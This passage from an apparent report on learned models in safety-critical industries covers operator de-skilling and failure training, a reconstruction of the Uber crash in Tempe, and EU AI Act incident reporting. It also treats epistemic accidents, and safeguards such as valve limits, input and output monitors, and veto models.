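Cockpit automation mostly follows written rules. For learned models, the best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

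The study had no control group, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Beginners may respond differently from experienced doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with the software later scored better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, so individual talent could account for the difference. A model may well teach beginners by pointing out what they missed, while experienced people gradually search less carefully.

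How well these findings transfer depends on the job. Searching a colonoscopy video for a small growth is similar to searching an ultrasonic scan for a crack, so the Polish result is a warning for inspection teams in nuclear power, rail and aircraft maintenance. Casner's result is more relevant to controllers, reactor operators and grid operators, who have to keep track of a changing situation. None of these studies tested people in those jobs.

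Aviation professionals are worried about de-skilling. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has published the results of an EASA survey in which 89.2 per cent of respondents wanted regulation in a case about de-skilling. In the same case, 76.5 per cent wanted EASA oversight, a higher share than in any of the other five cases in the published table.

### Practising with failures

Training can also help operators who have the skill to check an output but don't use it. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this with 24 people in a simulated process plant, where an automated aid diagnosed faults. They told one group that the aid might fail and let the other group experience failures during training. The second group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. Participants who checked least were the most likely to follow a false diagnosis.

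The kind of failure operators encounter in training also affects how they respond to later failures. In 2016, Juergen Sauer and colleagues trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulator and tested them a week later. Depending on the group, the automation worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them during training. Those who had practised only with missed faults were especially likely to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. The groups had developed different levels of trust in the automation during training, but these differences disappeared during the test session.

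These simulated plants have much in common with a control room, but the participants were not licensed operators and the aids were not learned models. A week is also far shorter than the interval between most refresher courses. A grid company or railway that introduces failure training should therefore measure how many wrong outputs its staff catch before the training and again several months later. Attendance records and satisfaction scores would not show whether the training had worked.

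Simulator scores may not show how well trainees retain a skill for real work. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment with 15 novices, some of whom trained on a surgical simulator. Five months later, the trained novices' simulator scores had fallen slightly, but their performance in an operation on a live pig had not.

### One session in the simulator

A session for pump analysts might use three cases, in an order the trainees do not know. The instructor runs the plant's current model on recorded data and answers requests for further evidence.

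| | Model is right | Model is wrong, with a plausible explanation | Model is outside its operational domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real condition | Worn bearing | Partly blocked suction pipe | Loose coupling on a pump restarted 20 minutes ago |
| Score and explanation | 0.93, mainly because of vibration | 0.12, mainly because the bearing is cool and the motor draws little current | 0.85, mainly because of vibration |
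| Other evidence | A handheld meter confirms the vibration | Flow is falling, and a technician hears rattling | The instructions exclude the first hour after a restart |
| Sound response | Confirm the fault and ask the control room to start the spare pump | Reject the score and ask for the spare pump | Set the score aside and inspect the pump by hand |
| Loses marks for | Delaying with needless further checks | Accepting the score because the explanation makes sense | Acting on the score alone |

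In the second case, the explanation correctly describes the model. A pump with a blocked suction pipe moves less water, so its motor does less work and draws less current. In the training data, a low current and a cool bearing usually meant a healthy pump. The trainee can discover the model's error only by looking at the flow or listening to the technician.

In the third case, the score happens to be right. A trainee who stops the pump because of the score gets the right result but would also have stopped a healthy pump that was vibrating after its restart. The examiner should therefore mark both the decision and the evidence the trainee used. Other useful measures are how soon the trainee doubted the score, whether they told the control room, and how confident they were.

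The correct alert discourages trainees from distrusting every output. Wrong outputs will be much rarer at work than in this session, so some sessions should contain none. Otherwise, trainees learn to expect a planted error.

Three cases are too few to show how reliably anyone catches errors. If the true catch rate is around 50 per cent, the plant needs about 96 wrong outputs to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Twelve analysts could reach that number in a year if each faced eight. The result would describe the team rather than any one analyst, but a safety case would need the team's rate.

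### Retraining after an update

The IAEA notes that the qualification of a fixed model remains valid until the plant starts using a new version. The plant should then also treat analysts' knowledge of the old version's errors as out of date, although their general knowledge of AI and pumps remains useful.

To find out what to teach, the supplier can run both versions on the same recorded cases. Suppose they disagree about whether to raise an alarm in 40 of 1,000 cases, and the new version is right in 28 of these. Accuracy has risen by 1.6 percentage points, and the supplier may announce only that. The analysts also need to know which 28 errors the new version corrected and which 12 it introduced, especially if most of the new errors involve pumps running at low speed.

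European aviation rules are a useful guide to how much training to give. Pilots moving to a different variant of an aircraft receive either familiarisation training, which gives them extra knowledge, or differences training, which also requires practice in the aircraft or a training device. For the pump model, a new screen layout might need only a briefing, but a new pattern of errors would justify a simulator session with some of the 12 cases. Someone other than the supplier should decide, because suppliers have a commercial reason to call a change minor, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

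The plant could also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks and keep the old one as the official source. The IAEA describes this approach for new AI systems. Analysts would see where the versions disagree before they had to rely on the new one. The console should show the version number so that someone returning from leave notices the change.

### Supervisors, maintainers and buyers

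A supervisor has to recognise when oversight has become a formality. An analyst who has agreed with the model's outputs for three months may have been right to agree each time or may have stopped checking. The supervisor can find out by asking what evidence the analyst used.

Maintainers can change a model's inputs without touching the model. A technician may see fitting a different make of vibration sensor as routine, but if the new sensor reads slightly higher, it raises every score the model produces. Maintainers should know which sensors supply the model and whom to tell before changing one, but they don't need to know how a neural network works.

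EASA wants instructors, examiners and regulators' inspectors to have awareness training as well. Its annual AI conference in 2025 opened with a training session for aviation authorities from several regions.

Buyers need to know enough statistics to question a supplier's figures. The IAEA warns that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other. If one pump check in 1,000 involves a real fault, a model that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate. A buyer should ask what share of faults the model misses and how many false alarms it raises. The IAEA also advises companies without AI experience to state the problem clearly, find out what training data they have and specify the performance they need, even if they hire a partner to develop the software.

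In aviation, EASA expects applicants to document the training and skills they assume users will have. Buyers in other sectors could ask suppliers for the same information and compare it with their own staff's training and skills. If the supplier assumed that every analyst could assess a pump by hand, a plant that no longer teaches this skill has lost a safeguard the design relies on.

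## Investigating an incident that involves a learned model

Even well-trained analysts will miss some failing pumps. When a pump breaks as a result, safety investigators try to find out why, so that the plant can prevent it from happening again.

Aviation has some of the best-developed rules for investigating incidents, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Prevention is the only objective of an Annex 13 investigation, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. A court or an authority may still want to assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires it to do so in separate proceedings.

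The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) follows the same principle. American law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). One practical benefit is that people can speak more openly. An analyst who closed a true alarm knows better than anyone what the screen looked like at the time, but may keep quiet if they could lose their job for answering.

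A court deciding whether the analyst was negligent can stop once it has compared the analyst's conduct with that of a competent colleague. A safety investigator also has to ask whether another competent analyst would make the same mistake.

### Reconstructing what the model did

Suppose a cooling pump seizes at 03:40 without an alarm. Its vibration and temperature had been high for hours, but a junction box carrying both signals had failed, and the plant's database kept repeating the last normal readings.

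To preserve the evidence, someone must first suspend automatic updates and copy the logs before the system overwrites them. The investigators need the exact model file, the alarm threshold and the software that prepares the readings, because a change to any of these can alter the result. They also need the inputs as the model received them, which in this case differ from what the sensors measured. Finally, they need a record of what the console showed and what the analyst did, with reliable times. If the clocks on the console and the model's server differ by 40 seconds, it may be impossible to tell whether the analyst dismissed a warning before or after new information appeared.

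Next, the investigators replay the event by running the preserved model on the recorded inputs. If the log shows a score of 0.10 and the replay also gives 0.10, they probably have the right model and the right inputs. If the replay gives 0.62, the supplier may have updated the model since the incident, or the model may also use earlier readings that the log left out.

Some models, including most language models in normal use, choose parts of their output at random, so one replay is weak evidence. Suppose a language model rated an equipment report as minor, and investigators run it 200 times on the same report without getting that rating again. If they used the same version and settings as in the incident, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model gives that rating less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. They cannot reproduce the original random choices unless the log recorded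 them.

A successful replay shows what the model computed but not which inputs caused the result. To find out, investigators change the inputs and run the model again. In the pump example described earlier, the alarm sounds when the score is above 0.50. Correcting only the false vibration reading raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and correcting only the false temperature reading raises it to 0.20. Correcting both raises it to 0.90, which would set off the alarm. An investigator who corrected one reading at a time would see no alarm and could conclude that neither false reading mattered.

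As well as changing inputs one at a time, investigators should change them together, starting with those that share a cable, a power supply or a recent repair. A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs, which a computer can usually test quickly.

This test shows that the model would have raised an alarm if it had received the true readings. Whether the alarm would have saved the pump depends on how long the bearing had left and how fast the night shift normally responds, which the test does not measure.

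Finally, investigators compare the incident with the training and test data. If none of the supplier's test cases contained a frozen reading, the published fault detection rate does not cover this kind of failure, and other plants with the same model may be exposed to it. But a gap in the data did not necessarily cause the error, because a frozen reading can look exactly like a steady one. A model that receives only the current values could not tell them apart, however many examples it had trained on.

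### The Uber crash in Tempe

The NTSB carried out a reconstruction of this kind after a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber developed the system and ran the tests, so it was both supplier and duty holder.

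The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the investigation, identifies the exact software version in the car. Uber gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. They used these to build a timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | Predicted no path |
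| 5.2 | Unknown object, by lidar (a laser sensor) | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted travel along the next lane |
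| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

The system normally used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either stationary or travelling along the next lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

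The cause of the wrong classifications is less clear. The NTSB writes that the system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. That explains the missing path better than it explains the label "vehicle", and the same report describes how the system could follow people it had classified as pedestrians elsewhere on the road. The investigators did not need to settle this question to find a remedy, because a wrong label would do less harm once the software kept an object's earlier positions.

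Other design choices used up the remaining time. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the system waited one second before braking. The operator got no warning when this second began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits, not just to reduce the force of an impact.

The data also allow a rough estimate of the effect of the one-second wait. Without it, the system would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car would still have hit the woman at between 30 and 35 mph because another setting limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Removing the wait and also using the higher limit that Uber adopted later would have reduced the speed to a little over 20 mph.

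Investigators also looked at what other systems would have done. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking switched on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo was assessing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

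Uber ran the crash data through its software from September 2018. The newer version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This shows that the sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash. But the newer version contained several changes, and the result does not show which of them was decisive. Its developers also had six months to learn from this crash, so the result does not show how well the software would handle a different one.

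The car's standard Volvo recorders gave investigators an independent check on speed and movement, and their data matched Uber's. The recorders had no data on how Uber's system had classified the woman, so the NTSB relied on Uber for that information.

### What the operator saw and did

The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down 6 seconds before impact and looking up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

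Without these records, investigators would have had only the operator's account. But recordings can also mislead. In the front camera's video, the woman appears about two seconds before impact, as if nobody could have seen her earlier. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much better lit than it looked in the video. In a police test there, an officer driving the car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

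The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. It directed its six recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle authorities, not to the operator. In the criminal case, by contrast, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

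### Why an organisation accepted the model

In the pump example, the replay shows that two false readings prevented an alarm, but not why the plant deployed a model that could not recognise a lost connection. To find that out, investigators need test reports, contracts, minutes of meetings, staffing plans, earlier complaints and interviews with the people who approved the model.

Much of the NTSB's report is about this second question. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras to check whether operators were paying attention, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, it had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good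 reason to expect that some operators would not be watching the road.

Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority. A risk assessment before the tests could have covered how to protect pedestrians until these problems were solved.

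Analysing the model's inputs would not have revealed these decisions. Similarly, congressional investigators learned from emails and memos why Boeing had told 737 MAX pilots so little.

People can ask these questions before anything goes wrong. In October 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that the House transportation committee wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the tool's risks.

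### Investigations in aviation, rail, nuclear power and energy

As of December 2026, there seems to be no equally detailed public investigation of a learned model in aviation, rail, nuclear power or energy, although a less prominent report may well exist. One reason is that these industries still use few learned models in roles where an error could directly cause an accident. Another could be slow publication, since about half of international air accident investigations have no final report (Ryan, 2026, *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*).

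It can also be hard to tell whether an accident involved a learned model. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that workers had put up the crane about two hours before the collisions. The crane operator was still examining the damage from the first drone when the second one hit. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire, according to the NTSB's factual report (2025).

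Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* explains that the MK30 uses an onboard perception system to look for a clear place to land. It is unclear whether that system is a learned model, or whether it should have detected a crane boom in flight. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reported that Amazon quickly completed an internal review and was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology. Amazon planned to change its procedures to account for moving obstacles.

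Amazon may be right that the system worked as intended, but a system can do that and still be unable to detect a new crane. An investigator would want to know what the sensors recorded, whether the perception system was monitoring the path ahead at that point in the flight, and why the second drone received no warning after the first collision. The NTSB did not investigate a later incident in Texas that caused only minor damage, and in such cases what anyone learns depends largely on the company.

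### Explanation tools as evidence

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that the railway industry has begun to use explainability for root-cause analysis in incident investigations. They do not describe a case, so it is hard to judge how well this works.

As in debugging, a heat map can suggest what to test. Suppose a model passed a cracked train wheel as sound, and the heat map marks a patch of grease as influential. The investigator can remove the grease from the image and run the model again. The result of that rerun is the evidence, and a heat map without one should be given little weight in a report.

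The investigator should distinguish between the explanation the operator saw at the time and any computed afterwards. The explanation the operator saw is evidence about their decisions, even if it misrepresents the model. For example, if the screen attributed a low score to a cool bearing, the operator may have stopped checking for that reason. An explanation computed later cannot replace the original, because some methods use random samples or reference data that may have changed. The system should therefore save each explanation it displays, together with the method's settings.

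Investigators have also begun to use AI in their own work. *Implementation of Artificial intelligence (AI) in Transport Accident Investigations* describes tools that transcribe cockpit recordings, find anomalies in flight paths and analyse maintenance logs. It warns that regulators and courts may be unable to follow how an opaque model reached a conclusion. A transcript is fairly safe to use because someone can check it against the recording. But if a model ranks the likely causes of an accident, the investigator needs separate evidence for each one.

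### Recorders and suppliers' data

Aircraft carry recorders so that investigators do not have to rely on whatever data happens to survive. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes a proposal by an international group of researchers, developers, insurers and officials to put a recorder in every autonomous system, from cars to robot lawnmowers. Gregory Falco, a member of the group, said that failures currently produce "a lot of shoulder shrugs".

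The group expected insurers, courts and customers to put pressure on companies, and did not call for government mandates. It also wanted companies to publish the recorder data and what they learned from interviews, so that independent analysts could suggest improvements for other manufacturers. Publishing interviews is riskier than publishing sensor data, because operators may say less if they expect the public or a prosecutor to read their answers.

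Storing the input data is not a serious problem for many industrial models. A plant that recorded 30 readings from each of 500 pumps every second, at four bytes per reading, would produce about 5 gigabytes a day. Video takes up far more space, so a railway might keep only the minutes around an unusual event. The difficulty is that the railway would have to define "unusual" without relying on the model, because the model's output would look ordinary if it missed an obstacle.

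How long to keep the data depends on how quickly errors are discovered. The AI Act's minimum of six months for logs may be enough when a pump fails overnight, but could be far too short when a model misses a crack during an inspection and the crack grows for three years.

Recorder data may be of little use without the supplier's help. In the Tempe investigation, Uber's chief of staff and a senior technical adviser from Volvo belonged to the NTSB's vehicle automation group, led by an NTSB investigator. The arrangement gave investigators access to people who understood the systems, but it also let companies with an interest in the outcome help interpret the evidence.

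If a plant's model runs on the supplier's computers, investigators may be unable to test the version involved in the incident because the supplier has already deleted it. The purchase contract could require the supplier to keep each version for an agreed period and to run it at an investigator's request. It could also require a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the model file, so that investigators can check whether the supplier is running the same file. If the supplier wants to protect trade secrets, investigators can choose the inputs and watch the test without taking a copy of the model.

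### The AI Act's incident reports

Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

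The supplier must then investigate. Before it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A supplier that rushed to retrain a faulty model could destroy the only copy of the version that failed. If duty holders identify a serious incident, Article 26 requires them to inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities.

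The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only incidents that have led to harm, so a plant would not have to report a dangerously wrong score that a technician caught in time. Aviation and nuclear power learn much of what they know about safety from such near misses. Only a few articles apply directly to AI in aircraft and trains, and Article 73 is not one of them, so those sectors rely on their own reporting systems. An airline could add the model version and the displayed output to its existing event form without waiting for a new rule.

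### Accidents that follow from reasonable beliefs

Investigators usually look for someone who made a mistake, but sometimes everyone acted sensibly on knowledge that turned out to be false. The sociologist John Downer proposed the term "epistemic accident" for such cases. His *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) develops the idea from Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988.

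Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, explains that the aircraft's designers had misunderstood how aluminium weakens under a particular combination of conditions, including small manufacturing flaws, a certain arrangement of rivets and salty air. They had never tested that exact combination, and the safety tests for the regulator did not include it either, so those tests could not reveal the misunderstanding.

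The general argument is that a test is useful only if it resembles the real world in every way that matters. But an unlimited number of things might matter, and testers can control only some of them. They have to choose which ones to include using the same knowledge they are trying to test. Some false assumptions will therefore survive even careful testing.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several ordinary faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted. Perrow's example is the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators learn little from a normal accident because the individual faults, such as a stuck valve, were already familiar, and the same combination will probably never recur. An epistemic accident can recur until someone corrects the false belief behind it, but engineers learn something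 new from it.

Learned models seem especially prone to epistemic accidents. Developers often take the training and test data from the same records. If the pump supplier collected both at plants where no connection ever failed, the model would not have been trained on frozen readings, and the test would not reveal this. The Aloha engineers could have written down what they believed about aluminium, but nobody can list the regularities a large network relies on, so nobody can check them one by one.

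Learned models may also make it harder to learn from accidents. Downer attributes aviation's safety record partly to decades of flying very similar aircraft, which meant that lessons from one crash still applied to the next design. If a supplier retrains its model every few months, a lesson about one version's errors may soon be out of date. Lessons about data and testing last longer. After the pump failure, the supplier could include lost connections in its tests of every later model.

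A company could also use the idea as an excuse, since it can always claim after an accident that nobody could have known. Downer accepts that individual cases are open to dispute. Engineers designed Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant for a smaller tsunami than the one that struck it in 2011. Their design reflected the best seismology then available, but arguably not what seismologists knew by the time of the accident.

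An investigator can test such a claim by finding out what people in the organisation knew beforehand. The claim does not hold for the Tempe crash. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included dummies that did the same. The company knew about the hazard but had not designed its software to account for it. The claim would not hold for the pump failure either if the plant's engineers had known for years that the database repeated old readings.

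Some learned models will still fail in ways nobody expected. In the later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessments of complex technologies can miss errors. A duty holder that accepts this argument cannot rely on testing and investigation alone, and has to plan for such failures.

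## Safeguards that do not depend on an explanation

Organisations can plan for unforeseen failures by arranging the plant so that a wrong output does little harm, whether or not anyone can explain it. Nuclear regulators and companies recently examined how far this approach can go in RegLab, an exercise coordinated by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA).

### The RegLab exercise

A RegLab is a sandbox like ONR's, in which regulators and industry work on an invented but realistic case. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) traces the idea to a British pilot in 2023 and an international one in November 2024. The international pilot covered AI that makes a plant's maintenance decisions on its own and AI that writes safety documents.

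The first full round dealt with anomaly detection. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025, from organisations in Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They imagined a larger-scale system similar to the pump model, which would monitor live data from many sensors and flag behaviour outside the plant's normal patterns. The plant would use it to detect faults early, follow changes in risk and schedule maintenance, but also to justify running "closer to the limits and conditions of operation".

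This last use is the most dangerous. If the system misses a fault that the ordinary alarms catch, the plant loses little. But a plant that reduces its safety margin because the system reports nothing wrong could be less safe than it would be without the system.

The participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (measures against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons), and examined it over two workshops. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they thought explainability was important for all uses but not enough by itself where the safety consequences are high. For those uses, they wanted defence in depth, with diverse and redundant barriers.

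OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says they also wanted AI systems to "show their working" with justifications that people can quantify and audit. This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian, British and American regulators' view that nobody can yet transparently interpret how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. A plant could already provide an auditable record of the inputs, the model version and the results of independent checks, which may be all the "working" anyone can expect for now.

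RegLab's conclusion is expert judgement about a hypothetical system, since nobody built the detector or measured its errors. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* also states that a RegLab does not endorse a technology or let it bypass regulation. The conclusion still carries some weight, because several of the regulators involved would have to judge a real application.

### A valve that a model can move within limits

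The most thorough safeguard is to make the plant safe for every output the model could give. Adelard considers this feasible only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems, such as a valve with a stop that prevents it from opening too far.

Suppose a valve controls the flow of water through a cooler. The water must never leave the cooler above 50 °C, and the plant would like to keep it at a steady 40 °C to reduce stress on the metal. A learned model adjusts the valve. In steady operation, the temperature of the water leaving the cooler is:

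T_out = T_in + Q / (4.2 × m)

T_in is the temperature of the water entering, Q is the heat it absorbs in kilowatts, and m is the flow in kilograms a second. The number 4.2 is the energy in kilojoules that warms a kilogram of water by one degree. An engineer can use the formula to calculate the flow for any condition:

| Condition | Water entering | Heat | Flow that just meets the 50 °C limit | Flow that gives 40 °C |
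|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst summer day | 25 °C | 5,000 kW | 47.6 kg/s | 79.4 kg/s |
| Mild day | 15 °C | 4,000 kW | 27.2 kg/s | 38.1 kg/s |
| Winter day | 10 °C | 3,000 kW | 17.9 kg/s | 23.8 kg/s |

The engineer sets a minimum of 50 kilograms a second, which covers the worst day with a little to spare. The maximum is 80, because any more would take water from another cooler on the same supply. Mechanical stops on the valve enforce both limits.

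The plant then has to prove that the worst case used for these limits really is the worst. If the river that supplies the water reaches 27 °C, the minimum flow gives 50.8 °C, so the plant needs a rule for disconnecting the model before the river gets that warm. The plant must also prove that every flow between the limits is safe in combination with every setting of its other controls.

Some movements between valve positions may be unsafe even if each position is safe. Adelard warns that a learned model can be unusually sensitive to noise in its inputs, which may make its output oscillate. A valve that swings from 50 to 80 and back every minute could wear out or expose the cooler to the temperature changes it was supposed to prevent. The plant therefore has to limit how quickly the valve can move as well as how far. It also has to show that the stops will hold even if the model's computer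 fails.

The safety argument for the 50 °C limit depends on an explanation of the cooler, which anyone with a calculator can check. It holds even if nobody can explain why the model chose a flow of 63 instead of 58, and even if the training data were poor or the model learned the wrong cue.

### Why safe limits do not justify the model

Adelard argues that safe limits are not enough to justify using AI, because a random number generator connected to the same valve would also keep the water below 50 °C. British duty holders must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so the plant must also show that the model is preferable to the alternatives.

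These limits would make that difficult. On a mild day, the model would have to reduce the flow to 38.1 to reach 40 °C, but the stop holds it at 50, so the water leaves at 34 °C. In winter it leaves at 24 °C. The model is useful only in hot weather, and for much of the year a valve fixed at 50 would work just as well. This is the trade-off Adelard describes, in which tighter limits make a system easier to assure but remove some of the reason for using AI.

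The plant could replace the fixed minimum with one that conventional software recalculates from the formula as conditions change. The model could then choose lower flows in winter, but the limit would depend on sensors. Suppose the inlet thermometer sticks at 10 °C while the river warms to 25 °C and the heat rises to 5,000 kW. The software calculates a minimum of 29.8, and the model, using the same thermometer, chooses 39.7 to keep the outlet at 40 °C. The limit allows this flow, and the water leaves at 55 °C. Because one faulty sensor can mislead both the model and the limit, the plant would need a second thermometer, preferably at the outlet.

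If conventional software can calculate the minimum flow, it can also calculate the flow for 40 °C, and the plant may not need a learned model at all. To be worth using, the model would have to do something the formula cannot, such as predict a change in heat before the water warms up. If the model keeps the temperature within 1.8 degrees of the target and a conventional controller keeps it within 2, the improvement would hardly justify retesting the model after every update.

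The case for using AI is stronger in other applications. Bye describes a tank in the chemical industry whose level a classic controller could not manage, but a learned model controlled it perfectly after training. In a joint paper, ONR (2024) and its Canadian and American counterparts mention larger potential benefits, such as analysing far more data than conventional methods can and sending fewer people into hazardous areas.

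### Monitoring inputs, confidence and outputs

If fixed limits would remove too much of the benefit, the plant can give the model more freedom and intervene when something looks wrong. Adelard distinguishes between monitors of the model's inputs, internal state and outputs.

An input monitor checks that conditions are still within the operational domain. For the valve, it could compare the heat and the inlet temperature with their permitted ranges. The monitor would not detect the stuck thermometer, because 10 °C is an ordinary reading. It could also miss ordinary readings that never occurred together in the training data, such as very cold water on a day of maximum heat.

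Cameras are harder to monitor because "enough light" is difficult to define for every image. The plant may do better to change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and a light meter. Researchers are also developing software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but it uses the training data to determine what is familiar. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such software.

Developers usually monitor a model's internal state through a confidence value. Some train the model to produce this value alongside its output. Others calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or from how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. In each case the value depends on the model it is supposed to check, which is why Adelard warns against reading it as a probability. It should not be used in reliability calculations either.

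If a confidence of 0.99 were the probability that an output is correct, a plant could expect about 100 errors in 10,000 such outputs. The real number might be 600, and most of them might occur during the same unusual operating condition. The plant can estimate the real error rate by counting errors among past outputs with that confidence, but the result would apply only to conditions like those in its records.

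An output monitor blocks any output outside a range known to be safe, but it cannot detect a wrong output within that range. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) accordingly rates risk by how detectable a model's failures are as well as by their effect on safety. Undetectable failures raise the rating from low to medium if their effect on safety functions is minor, and from medium to high if it is significant.

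Any monitor also needs a fallback. The cooling valve can open to its upper limit and a train can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Adelard thinks a conventional system will rarely be able to take over a task that needed AI, so control will probably pass to a person, who may have little time to understand the situation. Frequent false alarms or unnecessary shutdowns also put stress on operators and other equipment.

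### Checking outputs by other means

RegLab's participants suggested hybrid modelling, in which fixed rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output. They also suggested using a conventional method for the main analysis and the AI to supplement it.

How much a physics model can catch depends on its accuracy. If it predicts the water temperature to within 5 degrees, the plant has to tolerate differences of that size between the physics model and the learned model, and a 4-degree error by the learned model will go unnoticed. A very accurate physics model would catch smaller errors but might make the learned model unnecessary. Hybrid checks are therefore most useful where the physics model is accurate enough to rule out dangerous answers but not to find the best one.

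The second opinion can also come from another learned model. Adelard describes one arrangement in which a deep neural network makes the decisions and a decision tree or set of rules can veto any that seem unsafe. The second model can be much simpler, and therefore interpretable, because it only has to recognise danger. This suits systems that can fall back to a safe state after a veto.

A second check adds much less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first. If two checks each miss 5 per cent of dangerous outputs and their misses are independent, only 0.25 per cent will get past both. If half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a gap in the records used to train both models, at least 2.5 per cent will get past both, ten times as many. Developers can train the second model on a different part of the data, but Adelard notes that this has an unpredictable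 effect and does not remove errors in the requirements or in the data as a whole.

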